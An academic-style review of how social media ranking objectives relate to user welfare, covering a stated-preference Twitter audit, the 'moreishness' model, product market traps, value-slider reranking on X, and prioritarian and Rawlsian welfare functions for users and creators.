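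The fall in hostility was also one-sided. Ranking by readers' answers removed tweets from their political opponents and tweets that attacked their own side. Attacks on the other side barely changed, making up 33% of political tweets compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. The feed built on answers also had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side of the three feeds. Milli and colleagues warn that such a feed could reinforce what people already believe. They couldn't test whether readers would have welcomed civil posts from opponents, because there were only twenty tweets to choose from. By contrast, a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to the user's own racial or religious group. People may therefore endorse political loyalty on reflection.

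If readers sincerely want to see their opponents attacked, a preference account of the readers' welfare gives no reason to withhold those attacks. Any objection must come from the interests of the people attacked or from a view about what is good for public debate. The half-point deduction addresses such concerns without reducing the reader's satisfaction. It ranks a hostile tweet below others that received the same answer, but never below one the reader wanted less. The deduction cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets. It could do this because readers had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. If users rated posts from 0 to 100, ties would be rare, and a designer who wanted less hostility would have to decide how much of the reader's satisfaction to give up.

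### The impulsive and the reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use a model to explain how people can spend more time on a feed they hardly prefer. They compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

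In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and four numbers describe the session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so keeps the user scrolling. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

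A session then has two phases. The first lasts for as long as the reflective self still wants more, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item comes along that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring the reflective self nothing and cost W each. The expected session length T and the reflective self's expected welfare S are therefore

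T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows about the second phase and decides in advance whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the user stays away, and both T and S are zero.

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and that engineers gradually make the items more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed (T) | Reflective self's welfare (S) |
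|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who measure only session length see an improvement at each step until the user suddenly quits. If they stop at the longest session, the user's reflective self gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. The user keeps coming back as long as S is positive, and a higher p lengthens the session, so an optimiser will keep raising p until the user's whole gain is gone.

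Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the engineers had left p at 0 and raised q to 0.9, because the items held the reflective self's interest for longer, the user would again view 10 items, but S would be 10 instead of 0. Session length alone can't distinguish these cases. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that maximising session length comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. The second condition matters because a platform can also lengthen sessions with content that takes longer to serve its purpose, such as a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

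The model assumes that a person's actual preferences are those of the reflective self. A hedonist could object that an hour of idle amusement adds to a person's welfare even if they later disapprove of it. The model also shows only that people can spend more time on a platform without being better off, not how often this happens.

The model could explain the audit's results, but so could other factors. One may be angry replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that replies match users' stated values less well than likes and reposts do. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests that recommenders would favour impulsive behaviour even if nobody intended it, because engineers train them to predict behaviour accurately and fast reactions are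 easier to predict than considered judgements. Fast reactions are easier to predict because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person.

### What it costs to leave alone, and to leave together

In the two-selves model, staying away from the platform always yields the same W, so a user is never worse off on average than without the platform. A fixed W is reasonable for potato chips, but the value of being off a platform may fall as more of one's friends join it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by asking more than 1,000 students at American colleges to put prices on TikTok and Instagram.

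The experimenters used a standard method for eliciting honest prices. A student states the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks. The experimenter then draws an offer at random, and she deactivates her account and receives the offer only if it is at least as high as her price. Overstating her price could make her miss an offer she would have liked, and understating it could commit her to one that is too low.

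TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate their accounts if everyone else's use stayed the same, and Instagram users wanted $47. These amounts fell to $39 and $37 when the students assumed that the researchers had also asked all other participants at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at once, including the student's own. Users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team, also includes students who didn't use the platforms, which raises the average payments to $43 and $9.

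The two prices differ because they compare using the platform with different alternatives. Let u(1) be a student's welfare when she and others use TikTok, let u(0) be her welfare when only the others use it, and set her welfare in a world without TikTok to zero. The price of leaving on her own is u(1) − u(0), and the value to her of TikTok's existence is u(1). For the average user, u(1) − u(0) = 55 and u(1) = −24, so u(0) = −79. She is worse off using TikTok than if it didn't exist, but would be much worse off without it while others used it. Even fully rational people with perfect self-control can be caught in this situation, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap and liken to a prisoner's dilemma.

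A utilitarian sum over individual users has a serious problem when the value each user places on a platform depends on whether others use it. Suppose an analyst estimates TikTok's value to 100 average users by adding up what each would need to be paid to leave. The total is $5,500, yet the same 100 people would together pay $2,400 to have it switched off for all of them. Each of the 100 prices includes compensation for being left out, which nobody would need if everyone stopped. A utilitarian has to compare everybody using the platform with nobody using it, and the separate prices don't measure that difference.

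Ranking objectives can go wrong in the same way. If a platform starts notifying people about what their friends posted while they were away, being away becomes more unpleasant. Each user would then want more money to quit while their friends stay, and would probably spend more time on the platform, even if nobody is better off. Bursztyn and colleagues note that companies have an incentive to do this, and give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone. Asking users about individual posts, as the Twitter audit did, wouldn't reveal the problem either. A student can truthfully answer that she wants to see her friends' posts and still wish that she and her friends were all off the platform.

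The amounts may not represent users in general, because only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and college students aren't typical users. The joint deactivation was to go ahead only if the team recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms' existence even less, so the results would probably have been stronger without this doubt. When the team ran the same experiment with map apps, users placed a large positive value on them, which suggests that a general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't explain the results.

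The students were also asked directly whether they would prefer a world without each platform, and their answers don't match the prices as closely. About 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with the 46% who would pay for a joint deactivation. Among TikTok users, 33% said yes, compared with the 60% who would pay. A month without TikTok on campus differs from a world without it, which may explain some of the gap. A dollar also matters more to a poor student than to a rich one, so adding up dollars isn't the same as adding up welfare.

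### The case for behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers. Those answers may not predict what people do, and participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A person can say they want to watch a documentary without giving anything up, but watching it takes an hour they could have spent on something else.

Survey data is also scarcer than engagement data, by orders of magnitude according to Kleinberg and colleagues. The Twitter audit paid participants $10 to rate about twenty tweets, or roughly 50 cents a tweet, which no platform could afford for every post it ranks. Unpaid surveys are cheaper, but they reach only users willing to answer. If annoyed users respond and contented ones don't, a model trained on the responses will learn the annoyed users' tastes and apply them to everyone.

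People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Someone who wants to seem serious might ask for more foreign news and then scroll past it. The audit provides a little evidence that this doesn't fully explain its results. People who wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their political opponents, but the participants kept nearly as many as Twitter's ranking had shown them. They may not have thought that wanting to see these attacks made them look bad, though.

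A platform can use a small number of survey answers to check when its much larger record of behaviour is reliable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest testing whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey scores. If the scores fall, the platform should rely less on engagement. It could also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), so it measures how moreish the content is. The difference would be a poor objective, though, because a user who never opens the app spends no unwanted time on it.

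Many platforms already train models to predict survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings. According to Milli and colleagues, participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. Return visits are behaviour too, but in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence than session length of what a person wants on reflection. They don't help detect a collective trap, because a student who would pay to have TikTok switched off across her campus still has a reason to open it every day.

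## Values weighted by users: reranked feeds on X

Milli and colleagues paid people to judge posts in their Twitter audit. A platform can't do that for every post, but it could ask users once what they care about in general and apply their answers to every post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this for X. The designers offer a list of values and let each user decide how much each one counts, rather than applying one account of what is good to everybody.

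### Nineteen sliders

The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for values that people in every society would recognise. By a value he means a broad goal that guides a person's life and that matters more to some people than to others. The current version of his theory has 19 values in a circle. Those close together, such as caring and tolerance, have similar motives behind them, while those on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. They fall into four groups:

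- **Self-transcendence** includes caring, tolerance and equality.
- **Conservation** includes tradition, security and obeying rules.
- **Self-enhancement** includes achievement, wealth and power.
- **Openness to change** includes independence and novelty.

The language model GPT-4o reads each post and gives it a label from 0 to 6 for every value, where 0 means that the post doesn't support the value and 6 means that it expresses the value strongly. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 ("less of this") and 1 ("more of this"), in steps of 0.25. The score of post p for user u is then

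score(u, p) = Σᵥ wᵤ(v) · x(v, p)

where wᵤ(v) is the user's weight for value v and x(v, p) is the model's label. The system sorts the posts by this score and leaves ties in X's original order.

Two posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues publish with their labels show how the weights change the ranking. In one, a former Amazon vice-president explains how to get promoted. The model gave it 6 for achievement and 3 for dominance, meaning power over other people. The other describes a tour of Tesla's new computing centre and got 5 for achievement and 0 for dominance. Suppose a user sets achievement to 1, dominance to −0.25 and everything else to 0. The Amazon post scores 6 − 0.25 × 3 = 5.25 and ranks above the Tesla post, which scores 5. If the user moves the dominance slider one step further, to −0.5, the Amazon post drops to 4.5 and ranks below the Tesla post.

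The reranking score is a weighted sum like X's own, but its terms describe the post instead of predicting what the reader will do. X's predictions still influence the feed, because the system only reorders posts that X has already picked for the user's "For You" feed.

Adding up the labels may count much the same quality more than once, because neighbouring values often appear together. For a user who has turned caring, tolerance and equality all up to 1, a post with a 3 for each scores 9 and beats a post with a 6 for caring alone. The labels also give 0 both to a post that attacks a value and to one that has nothing to do with it, so turning up tolerance doesn't push a bigoted post below an unrelated one.

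The formula also scores each post separately, so a user can't ask for a mixture of posts. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants considered the diversity and balance of the whole feed when deciding what belonged in it.

### Recognising a feed by its values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell that the system had done what they asked. In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. The system then took about 270 posts from each person's own "For You" feed and sorted them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw the top twenty posts next to the top twenty in X's order, with the two feeds unlabeled and randomly positioned, and said which feed contained more of the value. Each person did this for four different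 values.

Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they could see the difference in about half of the trials. They were correct about 90% of the time for caring and for the preservation of nature, but only 62% of the time for the freedom to determine one's own actions. For avoiding upsetting others, they were correct 47% of the time, no better than chance, although only 17 people had a trial with that value.

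In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and the rest all 19. Participants then had to tell their own feed from X's, again four times, with new posts each time. People who had changed one slider were right in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more. Allowing for lucky guesses as before, the second group could see the difference in less than a quarter of the trials. Recognition didn't fall much further as people changed more sliders. The team decided to compare one slider with several only after looking at the data, and the steady decline it had planned to test for was not statistically significant.

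A smaller check with 69 people compared the reranked feed with a random shuffle of the same posts instead of X's ranking. Those who could move all 19 sliders recognised their feed in 69.4% of trials, compared with 61.0% against X's ranking. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this may be because X's order already reflects users' values to a small extent.

The team also compared the two orders for the 47 people who could move every slider, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average over 188 feeds was 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The tau does not establish this, since sorting the posts by length might also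 give a value near zero. X had also already selected all of the posts, which tends to weaken any correlation among them.

Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the new feed or were better off with it. Testing whether people can recognize the change is a reasonable first test, because a slider with no visible effect gives the user no real control. But someone can correctly identify which feed has more tradition in it and still find that feed dull.

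### X's ranking compared with its users' values

Epstein and colleagues measured more directly how well X's ranking matches what users care about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values in the posts. The team then estimated the "amplification" of each of the 19 values, meaning whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed.

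They then compared the order of these estimates with each participant's own ranking of the values, using a rank correlation that, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation with the user's own values was 0.302 for posts from followed accounts, with no difference between the parties, and −0.150 for amplification. People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, but X tended to select the posts that fitted those values less well.

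| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X amplified, in the replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The gap between the parties appeared again in a preregistered replication, but the negative correlation for Republicans didn't. The safer conclusion is that X's selection conflicted with Democrats' values and was close to neutral for Republicans. This difference could arise even if X treated both groups the same way. The amplification estimates seem to describe the algorithm's average tendency across all users, which was to promote posts about rules, security and tradition and to hold back posts about caring. That tendency would produce a negative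 correlation for people who rank caring above tradition.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's feeds. This need not contradict the audit, because they measured how much of each value the feed contained, while the audit measured the effect of X's ranking on posts from the accounts people follow. Pleasure can dominate a feed because so many posts are about it.

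Epstein and colleagues think that replies explain much of the mismatch. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to argue, and X has given replies a large weight. A Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes would then be shown more of them and argue again. The evidence for this is thin. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies the team recorded from 149 people, only about 65 (6.8%) were replies, and the team says that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

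In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, but that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. According to Bier, X had raised the predictor's weight fifteenfold for friends' posts the month before, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the audit was right about the cause, but the feed has since changed.

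Users also believed that X's selection fitted their values better than it did. People who don't notice a mismatch have little reason to look for sliders, and even those who have set their preferences once tend not to change them. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 15 people a tool for steering their YouTube Shorts feeds over ten days. Some were prompted to reflect while they watched, and revised their preferences 11.5 times on average. The others had to open the settings themselves and averaged 0.14 revisions, which would be one revision among seven people. If most users never move the sliders, the designer's default settings will determine what they see.

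### Who decides what a post expresses

Reranking a feed by a user's value weights works well only if the values in each post are labeled accurately. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained Americans to label values, removed those who failed a test, and had the remaining 1,079 label 5,211 posts from real feeds. The average rank correlation between two people's labels for the same post was only 0.201, and between a person's labels and GPT-4o's it was 0.165.

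This measure gives low scores even for small disagreements, because most labels are 0. If two people each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. But people disagree on simpler tasks too. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of annotators chose from a list of ten values to label the main one in short Russian texts constructed for the purpose, and they agreed 62.4% of the time.

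Many of the disagreements about which values a post expresses aren't mistakes. When a post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher, one reader thought it was about gratitude to those who help us, and another thought it was about the player's success. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post, so they may be projecting their own values onto what they read.

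Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defend GPT-4o's labels by comparing them with the average of several people's labels. The model was off by 0.95 points on average and individual people by 1.07. But the average rating for most values in this dataset is below 1, so a program that always answered 0 would probably do about as well. The recognition experiments are better evidence that the labels work. Caring is among the values that people disagree about most, yet they usually recognised a feed sorted by it, probably because individual disagreements matter less over twenty posts.

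Another solution is to give each reader different labels. In the labelling study, people answered 25 questions about sample posts, and a model used their answers to predict how each of them would label new posts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.334 with the person's own labels, which was higher than the correlation between two people's labels. The drawback is that a label then depends on the reader as well as the post. If a writer's appeal for refugees drops in someone's feed because the model predicts that this reader won't find it caring, the writer can't show that the label is wrong by pointing to the text.

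### What people value and what is right

Schwartz's theory describes what people care about. It includes dominance and wealth because people pursue them, but it provides no standard for judging whether they should, or how much tradition ought to count against tolerance. The theory supplies the terms the system uses for values, so any justification for the resulting order has to come from the user's choice of weights.

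A preference theorist could argue that people are better off with a feed that matches their considered values. Nobody has tested this for the sliders, which each participant used in a single session. It is also unclear how far the weights reflect considered values, since their average correlation with the questionnaire answers was 0.39. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 other people to think aloud as they moved the sliders, one turned up achievement to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned it down, because Twitter users "are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Both choices were sensible, but a designer would be wrong to read these weights as moral convictions.

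A liberal could argue instead that people reasonably disagree about how to live, and that a company shouldn't decide for them. This is a good reason to let one person have more adventure in their feed and another more religion, but a weaker one when people disagree about what they owe each other. If someone thinks X shouldn't help spread contempt for immigrants, a tolerance slider doesn't address her objection, because she objects to what appears in other people's feeds.

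Like X's own formula, the score leaves out the people a post harms. A post that falsely accuses a named man of burglary could earn a 6 for personal security and rank at the top for readers who value safety. The labels don't measure whether a post is true or how it affects its readers. One of the two sample answers that the researchers wrote for GPT-4o gives a post about people shot while carrying white flags a 6 for caring, so a reader who raises the weight on caring to see more kindness may get war footage.

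When users set the weights, self-transcendence values gained much more prominence than self-enhancement values (4.47 against 1.27 on the study's measure), so people generally didn't use the sliders to build selfish feeds. The designers worry more about uniformity than selfishness. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers", in which people see only what matches their values, would be "a very scary and dark reality". In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the audit, says feeds should strike a balance and help mend disagreements.

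Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from what is usual in the population, or adding posts that express opposing values but are widely appreciated. Either would help, but someone other than the user has to set the limit and justify it by something other than the user's own weights. Creators' interests raise the same problem. If most users lower the weight on a value, people who post about it lose exposure however good their posts are, and no user's score includes that loss.

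## Priority to the worse-off: welfare functions for users and creators

A ranking objective can take creators' losses into account if it has a term for every creator as well as every user. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) develops an objective of this kind that gives priority to the worse-off on both sides of a recommender, such as listeners and bands.

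### What each side gets from a ranking

A user's utility is the value of the items in the feed, with each value multiplied by the attention that the item's position receives:

uᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ μᵢⱼ · vₖ · Pᵢ(j, k)

Here μᵢⱼ is the value of item j to user i, such as the probability that the user will like it. The attention weights vₖ and the probabilities Pᵢ(j, k) are the same ones that define exposure. If a feed has an item worth 0.8 at the top and one worth 0.5 below it, the user's utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 1.12. Do and colleagues treat each item as a separate creator. The creator's utility is the item's exposure E(j), whether or not the people who see the item like it.

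Listeners in a music app do best when the system sorts each feed by how much the listener will value each song. From that starting point, the system can give an obscure band more exposure only by placing it above songs that some listeners would like better. The designer has to decide how much exposure to move and which listeners will get a worse feed.

### Lorenz curves

Do and colleagues compare distributions by their generalised Lorenz curves, which show the running totals of everyone's utility, sorted from lowest to highest. Utilities of 1 and 9 give the curve (1, 10), and utilities of 4 and 6 give (4, 10). The distribution of 4 and 6 "Lorenz-dominates" that of 1 and 9 because its curve is higher at one point and lower at none, which here means that the worst-off person has more and the total is no smaller.

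Two curves can also cross. Utilities of 4 and 5 give the curve (4, 9), which starts above (1, 10) and ends below it. Neither distribution dominates, so choosing between them means deciding whether three more units for the worst-off person are worth losing one unit of total utility.

A ranking is Lorenz-efficient if no other possible ranking does at least as well at every point of both the users' and the creators' curves, and better at some point. Do and colleagues propose this as the definition of a fair ranking.

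Lorenz efficiency is a fairly weak requirement. A feed sorted by predicted value normally satisfies it, even if a few stars get all the exposure, because any other order would lower some listener's utility and so the listeners' total. The requirement rules out waste, such as taking utility from the well-off without giving it to anybody, but it doesn't determine how much to redistribute.

### The welfare function

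Do and colleagues leave that decision to three parameters in a welfare function, which the system maximises:

W = (1 − λ) Σ ψ(uᵢ, α₁) + λ Σ ψ(E(j), α₂)

The first sum runs over users and the other over creators. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of creators relative to users. The exponents α₁ and α₂ set how much priority the worse-off get on each side. The function ψ(x, α) is x^α when α > 0, log x when α = 0, and −x^α when α < 0.

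For any exponent below 1, ψ is concave, so it rises more and more slowly. With an exponent of 0.5, raising someone's utility from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Moving a unit from a better-off person to a worse-off one therefore increases W, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse the gap between them. This is why Do and colleagues can prove that, if both exponents are below 1 and both sides have some weight, every ranking that maximises W is Lorenz-efficient.

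Where two curves cross, the exponent decides. The table gives the sum of ψ for the two distributions whose curves cross.

| Exponent | Utilities 1 and 9 | Utilities 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 8.22 | 7.74 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| −1 | −1.11 | −0.45 |

The order switches at an exponent of about 0.74. As the exponent falls further, the term for the worst-off person swamps the others, and in the limit the function follows leximin. This rule compares the worst-off people first, as maximin does. If they are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on up the list. (To reach this limit for creators, λ must also approach 1, because the terms for exposures above 1 shrink towards zero.)

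Maximin often ties systems that leximin can tell apart. If one system gives three users 0.1, 0.8 and 1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 1, maximin treats the two as equal, although the second is better for one user and worse for none. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) reports that 83% of the systems entered in a 2021 search competition tied when judged by their worst result, since nearly every system fails completely for somebody. On datasets of films, beers and books, all 21 recommenders in the study tied on the minimum, and leximin separated them all.

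### How the algorithm finds a ranking

When the objective includes creators, the system has to optimise all the feeds together. For 1,900 listeners and 2,500 artists, a full table of placement probabilities would have about 12 billion entries. Do and colleagues avoid building it by using a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956.

The algorithm begins with each feed sorted by value. It then works out how much W would rise if each user or creator had slightly more utility, and gives every item a new score for every user:

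score(i, j) = (1 − λ) · ψ′(uᵢ) · μᵢⱼ + λ · ψ′(E(j))

The slope ψ′ is large for those who have little. The system sorts each feed by the new scores, mixes the new orderings with its existing rankings, and repeats. The new orderings make up two-thirds of the mixture in round 1 but only about 2% in round 100, so the changes become smaller. At the end, each user has a set of ordinary orderings, each with a probability. Each round needs one sort per user, and the remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

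The score also places more of the burden of helping obscure bands find an audience on listeners whose feeds already suit them well. Suppose both exponents are 0, so that the slope is 1 divided by utility, and λ is one half, so that the two weights cancel. Song A is worth 0.8 to a listener and already has an exposure of 50. Song B is worth 0.6 and has an exposure of 20. For a listener with a utility of 10, A scores 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 and B scores 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so the obscure song ranks first. For a listener with a utility of 4, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.20, so the better-liked song ranks first.

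### Results for music and friends

Do and colleagues tested the function on the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm, using the 2,500 most popular artists and feeds of 40 places. They measured inequality of exposure by the Gini index, which is 0 when all artists get equal exposure and approaches 1 when one artist gets it all. At Gini values of 0.5 or less, their function preserved more total user utility for a given level of inequality than three rival methods. But when they measured inequality by the standard deviation, a rival method that directly penalises the standard deviation did best.

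Lowering the users' exponent from 1 to 0 and then to −2 raised the utility of the worst-off listeners but lowered total utility. The effects were stronger on film ratings, where an exponent of −2 helped the worst-off users a great deal but total utility fell very quickly.

Friend recommendation is a harder case, because users compete for each other's attention. Do and colleagues estimated the probability that any two of 13,000 Twitter users, each with at least 20 mutual follows, would follow each other. A person's utility covers both the suggestions they receive and the feeds in which they appear, so the welfare function needs only one sum and one exponent. Lowering the exponent from 1 to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but reduced total utility from about 17,000 to 6,400. The other nine-tenths together lost about 67 units for each unit the worst-off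 tenth gained.

A utilitarian would consider this a terrible trade-off, and many prioritarians would agree. At an exponent of −5, a small gain for one person counts 64 times as much as the same gain for someone twice as well off. Milder exponents reduce total utility less. They also did better than a penalty on unequal utility when total utility was within 20% of its maximum, which is probably where a platform would want to operate.

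Penalising inequality can leave everyone worse off. Do and colleagues describe five people who each receive one suggestion. The only possible matches are Ann with Ben, Ann with Cara, and Dan with Eve. If the system always suggests a possible match, Ann has a utility of 3, Ben and Cara have 1.5 each, and Dan and Eve have 2 each. Every match that Ben or Cara takes part in also involves Ann, so when the system treats Ben and Cara alike, Ann always has twice what each of them has. The only way to make all five equal is to give everybody zero, and a strong enough penalty on inequality produces that result. The levelling-down objection is usually a thought experiment, but here an optimiser would actually level down. The concave function avoids this because it always rises when somebody gains and nobody loses.

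These experiments treat the model's estimates of what people like as correct. They show how the function redistributes predicted utility, but nobody listened to the reranked music or was shown the friend suggestions.

### Weights that depend on rank

An exponent is hard to interpret, and few product managers could say whether they want 0.5 or −2. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, replace it with weights attached to people's places in the order from worst-off to best-off:

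g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the lowest utility, w₁ is 1, and each weight is no larger than the one before it. Economists call this a generalised Gini welfare function. With weights of 1 and 0.5, utilities of 1 and 9 score 5.5, and utilities of 4 and 5 score 6.5. With weights of 1 and 0.75, both pairs score the same. An operator can read the trade-off from the weights. A weight of 0.5 means that a gain of two units for the better-off person makes up for a loss of one unit for the worse-off.

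Do and Usunier prove that every Lorenz-efficient ranking maximises some function of this kind. The earlier function can't produce all of these rankings, whatever values its three parameters take. The rank weights can also target a named group, such as the least satisfied quarter of users. In tests on music, films and friend suggestions, the new functions gave better trade-offs than the earlier one on such goals. Do and Usunier expected this because they had chosen weights that matched the measures used in the tests. The new functions are harder to optimise because their slope jumps whenever two people change places, and the algorithm has to smooth out those jumps. On the film data it ran for 50,000 rounds, compared with 5,000 for the earlier function.

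The change also alters the ethics, because rank weights make a user's priority depend on everyone else's utility as well as her own, whereas under the 2021 function it depends only on her own. With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, a user with a utility of 4 has a weight of 1 if she is the worst off. If someone with a utility of 1 joins the platform, the first user's weight drops to 0.75, even though her utility is still 4. Prioritarians usually hold that a person's priority should depend on how badly off she is, not on how many people are worse off, so the 2021 function fits their view better. Rank weights suit someone who thinks that a person's position relative to others matters in itself.

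### From the average to the worst case

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, gives another family of objectives, named after the two theories at its ends. It applies to models that predict something about people, such as whether they will repay a debt, and treats each person's prediction error as a loss ℓᵢ. The designer minimises

L = (1/r) · log( (1/n) Σ exp(r · ℓᵢ) )

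As r approaches zero, L approaches the average loss, which a utilitarian would minimise. As r grows without limit, L approaches the largest loss, which Rigobon takes to be the philosopher John Rawls's concern. If each person's loss is 10 minus their utility, utilities of 1 and 9 give a lower, and therefore better, L than utilities of 4 and 5 at r = 0.05 (5.40 against 5.51), but a higher L at r = 0.1 (5.78 against 5.51).

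The formula is linked to Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Minimising L amounts to choosing for someone with risk aversion r who will turn out to be a random member of the population. Rigobon suggests that designers could therefore set r to match the risk aversion of the people affected, with low values for minor decisions and high values for credit or criminal justice.

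Rigobon tested the family on five standard datasets, none of which involves ranking. With simple models, raising r clearly reduced the largest loss but raised the average loss on two datasets, one on repeat offending and one on crime rates. On the other three, it did little for the worst-off person. More complex models helped the worst-off person more. On the repeat-offending data, neural networks with more layers reduced the largest loss without raising the average. If this also holds for recommenders, a platform might help its worst-served users more by improving its model than by changing its welfare function.

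### Whether Rawls's theory applies to a feed

Unlike Do and colleagues, who base their function on welfare economics, Rigobon and Diaz rely on Rawls. Rawls's theory has two principles, which *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) quotes in their 2001 form. The first gives everyone the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". This last requirement, called the difference principle, is the source of maximin objectives in computer science.

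An objective that contains only the difference principle leaves out basic liberties and equal opportunity, which Rawls ranked above it. Liberties come first, so no gain in income can make up for a loss of free speech. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a 2026 paper that applies Rawls to AI, keeps this order and holds that efficiency can't justify practices that undermine basic liberties. A programmer would have to express this priority as a constraint, not as a term in the welfare function. Rigobon calls his own account of Rawls "greatly simplified" and assumes that liberties and equal opportunity are already in place.

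The goods are different too. According to *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), Rawls's principles govern rights, opportunities, income and other goods that society produces. A listener who gets a dull playlist doesn't lack any of these because of it, and bad recommendations don't put a rich listener with unusual taste among the least advantaged. Exposure can affect income and opportunities, since news outlets earn money from it and whether someone finds a job can depend on which recruiters see their profile. The difference principle is therefore easier to defend for creators' exposure, or on a job site, than for listeners' enjoyment.

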